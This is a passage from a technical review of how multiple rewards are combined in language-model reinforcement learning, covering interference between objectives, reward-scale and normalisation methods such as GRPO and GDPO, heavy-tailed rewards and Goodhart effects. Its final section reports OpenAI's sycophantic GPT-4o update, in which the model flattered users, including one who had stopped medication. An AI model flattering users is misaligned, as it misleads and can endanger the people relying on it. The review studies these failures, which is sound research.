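| XSum, news summaries | Coverage | 0.24 | 0.05 | Length 44 → about 4 |
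| GSM8K, school mathematics | Accuracy | 0.08 | 0.85 | Clarity 0.06 → 1.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | Helpfulness | 0.39 | 0.72 | Harmlessness stayed at 0.999 |

For the summaries, coverage is the share of the reference summary's wording that the model reproduces, and faithfulness is the share of the model's wording that appears in the reference. Every word of a four-token summary can appear in the reference, so faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79, far more than coverage fell. With equal weights, the total favoured a useless summary, and training reached this degenerate optimum by neglecting coverage.

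Lu and Jiang say an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than the normal fluctuation between evaluations and by more than 15% of its observed range, while another objective improves. They chose 15% after seeing that training on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while several multi-objective runs lost 23% to 45%. That gap is wide enough that a slightly different threshold would make little difference. The test doesn't check whether the weights were chosen to allow the decline, and it doesn't count objectives that stall without declining.

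By this test, 19 of 30 runs on MATH-500 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. The runs tested ten methods (the nine, plus one that Lu and Jiang designed) on each of three small models. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. With clipping, the count was 21, again nearly all on Qwen2.5.

Accuracy might have fallen even without competition, since reinforcement learning can be unstable. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained the base version of Qwen2.5 on each objective separately, three times each.

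| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final clarity | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Competition explains more than half of the fall, and it also lowered the peak from 0.59 to 0.50. Clarity is probably not the cause, because training on accuracy alone already produced most of the clarity. Conciseness is more likely, because a language model works through a problem in the text it writes, and a response of 113 tokens leaves little room for that.

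Whether this loss was an acceptable trade under the weights depends on how length is scored. The three final scores add up to 2.32 for the combined run and 2.03 for the accuracy-only run, which makes the trade acceptable. But each run's conciseness score is relative to its own earlier responses, so it can't be compared directly between runs. Without conciseness, the accuracy-only run is ahead, at 1.43 against 1.35.

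### Methods that combine gradients

IFEval is a clearer failure of training. Here helpfulness is a stand-in that rewards responses for length up to 150 words, so it pulls against conciseness, and the third objective is the share of explicit instructions followed. The four gradient-level methods look at how each objective would change the network's parameters, or how fast each is improving, and balance the objectives accordingly:

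- MGDA takes the weighted average of the objectives' gradients that has the smallest length, which gives a direction that harms no objective to first order.
- GradNorm adjusts the weights so that objectives learning at different speeds have gradients of suitable size.
- Nash-MTL picks the update that maximises the product of the objectives' gains, as in a bargaining problem.
- FAMO shifts weight towards objectives that are improving slowly.

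The last column of the table adds up the final scores with equal weights.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 2.31 |
| Fixed weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 2.56 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 2.50 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 2.37 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 2.26 |
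| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 | 2.47 |

The equal-weight run scored lower on the equally weighted sum, which it was trained to maximize, than a run with different weights and than three of the four gradient-level methods. The same is true if we leave out conciseness, whose standard shifts. So training stopped short of a policy with a higher total that the same model could reach, and the run's low helpfulness can't be explained as a tradeoff needed to get the highest total.

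None of the four methods works in every case, though. MGDA and FAMO raised helpfulness to its maximum but hardly improved instruction following, which started at about 0.50. With Nash-MTL, helpfulness varied greatly between runs. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak with all four methods on both small Qwen2.5 models. MGDA had the largest drop of any method, 0.42 on one of those models. MGDA's guarantee covers only very small steps along exact gradients, but real training estimates gradients from a few sampled responses.

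### What the covariance law misses

If the law described real training well, an objective would fall when its covariance is usually negative. For each objective, the next table shows the share of prompts with a negative covariance under equal weights, alongside how the objective changed.

| Objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval helpfulness | 42% | Fell by 0.04 |
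| MATH-500 accuracy | under 1% | Fell by 0.14 from its peak |
| MBPP tests passed | 0% | Fell by 0.14 |
| XSum coverage | 2% | Fell by 0.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 29% | Rose by 0.33 |

The law predicts the smallest decline but not the three largest. It also wrongly predicts a decline on the safety data, where the average covariance was slightly negative but helpfulness nearly doubled. Gradients that point in opposing directions are a more common warning sign, but they were no better at predicting declines. The objectives' gradients rarely conflicted on the three models where Lu and Jiang measured them.

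The law probably misses these declines because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose every sampled answer to an easy problem is correct. Accuracy then has no variance on that problem, so only clarity and conciseness influence the update. The model learns to write less, and it may also write less on harder problems that need more working. Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law being local, covering only one update. That can't be the whole explanation, because if every update raised an objective, all of them together would raise it too.

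The law also doesn't explain why models differ so much. The same training procedure harmed the small Qwen2.5 models in nearly every run, but in Qwen3-1.7B only the plain sum caused interference. Among the larger models, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B also ended well below where they started.

To account for this, Lu and Jiang use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the total is far below its best value. Training then can't stall at a poor policy. They prove that the condition holds if the following constant is positive:

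$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\Big(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\,\gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\Big).$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that the policy gives the best response, $s^*$ is that response's total, and $B$ is an upper limit on the size of any total. The factor $\gamma$ is larger if the tokens of a response pull the parameters in similar directions, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's output. The proposed explanation is that a model that already writes short, correct solutions fairly often will learn to write more of them, while one that rarely does will end up writing short, wrong ones.

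That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't support it, because $\mu$ is never positive under its assumptions. The theorem assumes that no token has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$ until the policy is optimal. For a best response of $L$ tokens, $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is then at most $1/(L\varepsilon)$. The definition of $\gamma$ implies that it is at most $\sqrt{2L}\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}$. The first term in the brackets is therefore at most $\sqrt{2/L}\,B\sigma_{\max}$, which is always less than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. Lu and Jiang also didn't measure the constant in any model, because the calculation would take too much computation.

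Response length follows the difference between models more closely. Qwen3-8B shortened its responses from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, while the other four large models ended at about 100. When equal weights did harm Qwen3-1.7B, its responses had shrunk to about 210 tokens. It is still unknown why some models stop shortening their responses in time.

### A controller that watches the covariance

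Lu and Jiang turned the law into a training method called COVER. For each objective, it keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between the reward and the strength with which the update reinforces each response. If this average is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the objective's weight:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \exp\!\big(\eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)\big),$$

where $\eta_w$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weights never decrease, and if every covariance meets its target, training continues as a weighted sum with the current weights.

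In single runs on MATH-500, one Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell from its peak by 0.04 under COVER and by 0.14 under equal weights. But averaged over three runs, accuracy fell slightly more under COVER with its default accuracy target of 0.15 than under equal weights (0.157 versus 0.141). A target of 0.40 reduced the fall from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but it also lowered conciseness from 0.96 to 0.86.

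At that higher target, the method no longer works as a feedback controller. The covariance never reached 0.40, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it was 74% of the total. A schedule that simply increased the weight might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report that comparison for MATH-500. On IFEval, they compared COVER with weights fixed at its averages. COVER scored higher on instruction following (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

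COVER also reduced the decline on MBPP from 0.141 to 0.090, but again lowered conciseness. On the news summaries, it didn't stop coverage from losing almost half its value within ten steps, when coverage's weight had risen only from 33% to 35% of the total. With the seven-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 helped, but higher targets didn't reliably prevent the collapse in accuracy that also occurred under equal weights.

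A low covariance can also mean that an objective has nothing left to gain. In the safety runs, harmlessness was at 0.999 from the start and hardly varied, so its covariance was close to zero. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, until it reached about 70% of the total. This did no damage, because a reward that doesn't vary has no influence on the update, but it could if the reward later began to vary again.

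### Side rewards in a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a case from outside a controlled study. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a text collection. The reward was the sum of five terms. Two rewarded the answer's overlap with the correct one and how well the retrieved passages supported it. The other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

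At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and retrieved passages supported about 88% of the answers, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on response length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

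Verma blames the structure of the sum, because each side reward is added whether or not the answer is right. The remedy was a gate that scales the side rewards in proportion to correctness. The covariance formula suggests how this goes wrong. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, correctness doesn't vary, so the side rewards alone determine which wrong answer the update reinforces.

*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much reward went to wrong answers when training added two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the requested language. Incorrect responses received between 44% and 82% of the total reward. Dropping the language reward did not solve the problem, because only 8.7% of responses then used the requested language.

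The search-agent evidence is only suggestive. Verma warns that the project first compared versions of the agent on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Two later evaluations of the same agent, with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the decline from 26.8% to 19.9%. Competition also can't be the only cause of collapse, because a run that rewarded only answer overlap collapsed at around step 600, with the agent making far too many searches. The side rewards did harm when the agent could earn them with wrong answers, but some of them also prevented bad habits.

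Easy rewards don't always crowd out difficult ones. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes two models that write peer reviews and authors' replies, trained on a total that includes rewards for correct format and proper tool use. Those two rewards reached their maximum within 100 steps, and the harder rewards, for content and factual support, improved over the next 700. This fits the covariance formula, because a reward that every response earns no longer varies and so stops influencing the update. The conciseness reward on MATH-500, by contrast, could keep influencing the update because its standard kept tightening.

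### Small models and frontier training

The largest model Lu and Jiang tested has eight billion parameters, and they avoided learned reward models because errors in those models would have added noise. Commercial developers use far larger models and often rely on learned rewards. The study's only safety reward came from a toxic-language classifier whose scores were already at their ceiling, so the results don't show helpfulness and harmlessness competing. The differences between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also make it risky to extrapolate from one family to another.

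NVIDIA's reports on larger models are more encouraging. The company had trained earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, but it trained the next generation on all of them at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) shows scores on many benchmarks rising together under this approach. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training in 21 environments, including mathematics, code, chat and safety. Training in all of them at once produced stable gains, while training in only one caused severe losses elsewhere. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), training on a mixture of three kinds of task did not lower benchmark scores, although that stage lasted only about 70 steps.

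However, as in the multi-task robot experiments, NVIDIA scored each prompt's responses only on the reward for that kind of task. In the MATH-500 and search-agent experiments, every reward applied to every response. NVIDIA's results therefore don't show whether a large model would stay accurate if a conciseness reward also applied to the answers scored for accuracy.

Other developers avoid training on everything at once. *UI-MOPD* (2026) describes a "seesaw effect", in which training for one capability tends to damage another. It lists several large models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, whose developers trained specialists separately and then merged them. The usual way to merge them is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The combined model generates a response, a specialist chosen for that type of task gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the combined model's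 probabilities towards the specialist's.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists in this way, including one for safety and one for human preference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), developers often choose this route when it is hard to improve a leading model on all capabilities directly.

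The popularity of specialists suggests that interference is a practical concern for large models too, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Developers may also choose separate training for other reasons, such as being able to test each specialist before merging. Separate training also moves some conflicts into a single specialist instead of removing them. Beam's alignment specialist still has to learn helpfulness and safety together, the objectives most likely to conflict within a single response.

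## Differences in scale, and how normalisation loses information

Equal weights don't give rewards equal influence. By the covariance formula, a reward affects training only as far as it varies among the policy's responses, so scores from 0 to 10 usually outweigh scores from 0 to 1. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the size of the effect for DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups of responses are large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

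$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ among the responses. In their simulated example, one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training follows the second reward almost exclusively.

The same team trained three models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The models were trained to maximise the sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of accuracy, and a readability score that varied more. With Llama 3.2, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A language model acting as judge preferred its output to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons.

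### Where a learned reward gets its scale

A developer can read the range of a rule-based reward off the rule. The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward depends on how predictable the labellers' choices were, because the gap between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer a tidy answer to a messy one, but only 75% prefer a correct medical answer to a wrong one, because the mistake is hard to spot. A perfect fit gives gaps of $\log 99 = 4.6$ for tidiness and $\log 3 = 1.1$ for correctness. At equal weights, tidiness then counts about four times as much, although nobody decided that it matters more. Hiring medical experts as labellers would widen the correctness gap and so increase its influence, even with the same weights.

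*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise attributes the reliability of labels to the labellers' ability and the difference between the responses, neither of which measures importance. Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response doesn't help if the training loss doesn't use the answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), when the model correctly scores the better response 3 points higher, the standard loss is 0.049 whether the labeller called that response slightly better or much better. A scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference.

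Real reward models follow the log odds only roughly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted gaps about as large where annotators disagreed as where they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. The training method is a likely reason. A reward model is trained by logistic regression on differences in reward (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so if a large network can fit all its training comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its scores are scaled up. The scale then depends partly on when training stops, which has even less to do with importance than the log odds do.

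### Harmless and harmful offsets

Adding a constant to one reward doesn't change the optimal policy for the sum, but changing that reward's units can. The constant also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.

A mixture is sensitive to both. The energy of an equal mixture of two models is, up to a constant,

$$E_{\text{mix}}(y) = -\log\big(e^{-E_A(y)} + e^{-E_B(y)}\big),$$

and adding $c$ to $E_A$ multiplies the first model's contribution by $e^{-c}$. If the two models started with equal shares, an offset of 1 leaves the first with 27%, and an offset of 3 leaves it with 5%. Learned energies often have arbitrary zero points, so a developer has to align them before mixing.

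Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, trained two energies separately, each on four clusters of points in a plane. Samples from the sum of the energies landed between the two sets of clusters. Samples from the mixture covered both sets but favoured the second. They attribute this tilt to an offset of 0.023 between energies on a scale of about 62. The offset would tilt the mixture in that direction, but it seems too small to explain the result. On its own, it would turn an even split into 50.6% against 49.4%, a smaller difference than chance alone would produce among their 5,000 samples. Some other error in the learned energies or the sampling probably contributed.

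### An energy that hardly counted

Shinde (2026), in *Energy-Based Constraint Networks*, encountered the scale problem when adding energies to detect manipulated pictures of faces. One network checked for structural faults such as inconsistent lighting. Shinde tried to add a second signal for frequency patterns, which reveal the fine texture that image generators tend to smooth away. In most attempts this signal contributed less than 3%. One attempt reached about 10%, but training was unstable.

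Shinde attributes the problem to the two signals coming from different kinds of features, which produced energies on incompatible scales. The remedy was to draw the frequency measurements as a picture and pass it through the same image encoder the structural branch used, which turns an image into lists of numbers for other networks to use. With a separate branch trained on that output, the frequency contribution rose to 44.4%.

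Scale may not be the whole explanation, because the shared encoder also changed what information the frequency branch received. The training loss pushes the energy of a genuine image towards 0 and that of a manipulated one above 5:

$$L = E(\text{genuine})^2 + \max\big(0,\; 5 - E(\text{manipulated})\big)^2.$$

A branch that can't tell the two apart does best by giving every image an energy of 2.5, so its energies have no spread and it has no influence. As with Bradley–Terry training, the spread reflects how predictable the labels are. A test that rescaled the weak branch's energy without changing its inputs could distinguish between the two explanations.

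A branch that contributes more to the sum is also not necessarily more useful. Shinde measured how often each branch gives a manipulated image a higher energy than a genuine one, where guessing scores 0.5. The frequency branch alone scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on three test sets, while the structural branch scored between 0.82 and 0.96. The finished system uses the frequency branch only for datasets expected to contain the faults that branch is meant to detect.

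### Heavy tails

Rewards with the same standard deviation can still have unequal influence if one produces extreme scores more often. When two rewards are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to an unusually high total in proportion to its variance. But if one reward is heavy-tailed, meaning its probability of exceeding a high score falls more slowly than any exponential, a single extreme score from it can make up almost the entire total.

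Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a reward that is the sum of a response's true quality $V$ and an error $X$. The mathematics applies equally to two accurate rewards. Their theorem has four conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite average.
- $X$ is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent draws of $X$ exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one draw does, because a single extreme draw is nearly always responsible.
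- The tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, so that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ approaches zero as $t$ grows, for some $p > 1$.

It follows that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Choosing only responses with extremely high totals then does not raise $V$ on average. For example, let $V$ be normal with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $X$ be at least 1 and exceed any $x > 1$ with probability $1/x^3$. The standard deviation of $X$ is 0.87, slightly less than that of $V$.

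| Lowest total accepted | Share of responses accepted | Their average $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Moderate selection improves both terms, but strong selection improves only $X$ unless the tail of $X$ is light enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average $V$ after selection grows without limit as the threshold rises if $X$ and $V$ are independent, $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ approaches zero, and $V$ has a finite overall average but no upper limit.

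A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the reference policy, so one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. Raising the probability of such responses to 0.1% adds at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If the tail were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. For a heavy-tailed reward, the total $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists. This part of the argument holds without independence.

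Current reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model and the smaller model's scores for random text were both roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Replacing 1% of responses with the best text they found would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails are more plausible for rewards based on quantities such as trading profits.

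Light tails alone aren't enough, because the error in a real reward model probably depends on quality. In one of their examples, quality $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error $X$ has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The very highest totals then all come from responses of middling quality.

A difference in spread can also mislead selection without any heavy tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a system that samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

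$$n^* = \exp\!\Big(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. With a lead of 1.5 points and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 90 samples.

### How GRPO loses information

Dividing by the spread might seem an obvious cure. GRPO already does this, but only after adding up each response's rewards to get a total $s_j$. Within each group of responses to a prompt, the advantage is

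$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how normalisation loses information, using a group of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because the gap and the standard deviation both double, and so do totals of 1 and 2. Training therefore reinforces a response that scores higher on both rewards no more strongly than one that scores higher on only one.

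Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same formula in MO-GRPO. GDPO adds a second normalisation over the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Leaving out that last step, the example becomes:

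| Rewards of first response | Rewards of second response | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO gives a response that wins on both rewards twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. It treats the first and last rows alike, which is reasonable because the responses in each row differ on one reward.

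Adding the rewards also loses information about which reward the points came from. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves for continuous rewards that a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward if the other responses in the group are fixed. GDPO can separate responses with equal totals, but less often than Liu and colleagues suggest. They state that GDPO produces non-zero advantages for three responses whose first rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and whose second rewards are 0, 0 and 1. However, the normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they sum to zero for each response.

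In general, GDPO amounts to a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is divided by that reward's standard deviation in the group. It gives responses with equal totals different advantages only when those standard deviations differ. Whether that counts as recovering information depends on what the developer intended. If the developer set equal weights to make a point on either reward worth the same, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages.

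### Results of normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they rewarded correct calls and correct format. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. For code, they rewarded passing tests and staying within the limit, but gave the length reward only when the code passed every test. In some code runs, they also rewarded code that ran without errors. The mathematics rows show results on AIME, a difficult competition, and the code rows are averages over four test sets.

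| Training run | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Other measure, GRPO | Other measure, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
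| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |
| Code, two rewards | 60.9% | 63.4% | 12.3% too long | 12.1% |
| Code, three rewards | 61.9% | 62.0% | 15.5% too long | 12.1% |

In the last row, the share of programs with errors also fell, from 14.2% to 12.8%. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. AIME is the test most favourable to GDPO. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, though it kept more answers within the length limit in all fifteen. The three models had scored 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% on AIME before training, and all of them scored lower after training with either method, so GDPO didn't remove the conflict between accuracy and length.

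Separate normalisation made a larger difference in the translation experiment. With it, the judge preferred the trained Llama model to the original in 69% of comparisons, compared with 36% without it. The other two models also improved. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2% over GRPO in answering questions about images.

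Other evidence is less favourable to GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. Compared with GRPO, GDPO changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes and raised it by 1.6 points at the largest. Verma tried four variants in the search-agent project, and according to the logs, none beat the existing method, which scaled the side rewards by correctness. One variant crashed and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence against GDPO. Verma's diagnosis of the first failure is still plausible. With five uncorrelated rewards, separate normalisation reduces the correlation between correctness and the advantage to $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45.

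### What normalisation amplifies

Normalisation can turn a trivial difference into a full-sized update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight responses in which seven have the same reward and the eighth scores very slightly higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if it were the only correct answer. If the difference is just noise in a reward model, training reinforces the noise. Under GRPO, larger differences in other rewards would usually outweigh it, but GDPO gives each reward the same spread, so they no longer do.

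Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero when every response gets the same reward. The constant has little other effect unless it is about as large as the standard deviation.

Rules that almost every response passes get a similar boost. If a share $p$ of responses passes, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies the reward by 2 when half the responses pass, and by about 4 when 15 out of 16 do. Suppose 16 responses include eight that are correct, eight that are safe and 15 that are well formatted. These are the GDPO advantages of two of them, before the batch step:

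| Response | Total | Correctness | Safety | Format | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe, badly formatted | 2 | +0.97 | +0.97 | −3.75 | −1.81 |
| Wrong and unsafe, well formatted | 1 | −0.97 | −0.97 | +0.25 | −1.69 |

The response with the higher total gets the lower advantage, because its formatting mistake is rare in the group.

Dropping the division avoids this, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division makes rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 indistinguishable from 0, 0.5 and 1. In its experiments, training improved faster and reached higher rewards with a fixed scaling factor instead. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, however, GRPO without the division produced correctly formatted output 0% of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the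 format reward only from 0 to 1. When responses to a prompt differ only in format, the division enlarges the small gap between their rewards, and without it the signal may have been too weak.

Another option is to measure each reward's spread once. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) samples many responses from the model before reinforcement learning, calculates the average and standard deviation of each reward, and keeps those numbers fixed. The total then remains an ordinary weighted sum, and a reward doesn't gain weight because the responses to one prompt are alike. But the fixed numbers may become outdated as training changes the model.

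CorrGRPO keeps the plain sum and changes only what GRPO divides it by. In its example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance that determines the divisor. The method replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which don't depend on units. It had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes. But the divisor is the same for every response to a prompt, so a reward with a wide range still dominates their ranking. Also, if two binary rewards are exact opposites within a group, their correlations sum to zero. With unequal weights, the method then divides a non-zero difference by almost zero.

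No form of normalisation makes the weights reliably reflect priorities when one objective is much easier than another. In the mathematics task, models trained with GRPO and GDPO both reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. When Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the seven-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. They got more predictable control by giving the length reward only for correct answers.

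## Two incidents in deployed models: flattery and goblins

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has explained two failures that reached the public. In the first, a new reward seems to have outweighed an older one. In the second, a reward changed responses that the company had never applied it to.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists worse cases, including praise for a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. On Sunday 27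 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of them was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and says user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

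OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for the model included avoiding it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in a trial with a small share of users, people preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the trial results.

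The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it also used thumbs ratings to measure success. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model scores better both in training and in the trial. A user trial can catch other faults in a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot at Meta. For the twelfth, a reward model scored the new responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. The user trial of that version exposed the problem when a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Such measures are less likely to catch flattery, because flattery tends to raise them.

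### Neglect, a scale problem or a faulty reward

OpenAI mentions the "relative weighting" of its reward signals, which suggests a weighted sum. But it has not published the formula for combining them, the weights or a record of each reward during training, so any diagnosis relies partly on inference.

A simple sum could explain why each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each move the total by 0.6 points towards flattery. Suppose also that the reference policy gives both answers the same probability and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

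| Changes made | Frank answer's lead in the total | Probability of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Either one | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Both | −0.2 | 88% |

In the last row, the primary reward still scores the frank answer a full point higher. Nobody has altered this reward or reduced its weight, but it no longer decides the outcome. Testing each change alone would not have revealed this.

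The flattering answer would then be a degenerate optimum, because it has the highest total reward but fails the primary reward's purpose. Neglect is also possible, but establishing it would require data on how the primary reward's score changed during training. OpenAI says only that this reward lost influence, which could happen even if its average score kept rising.

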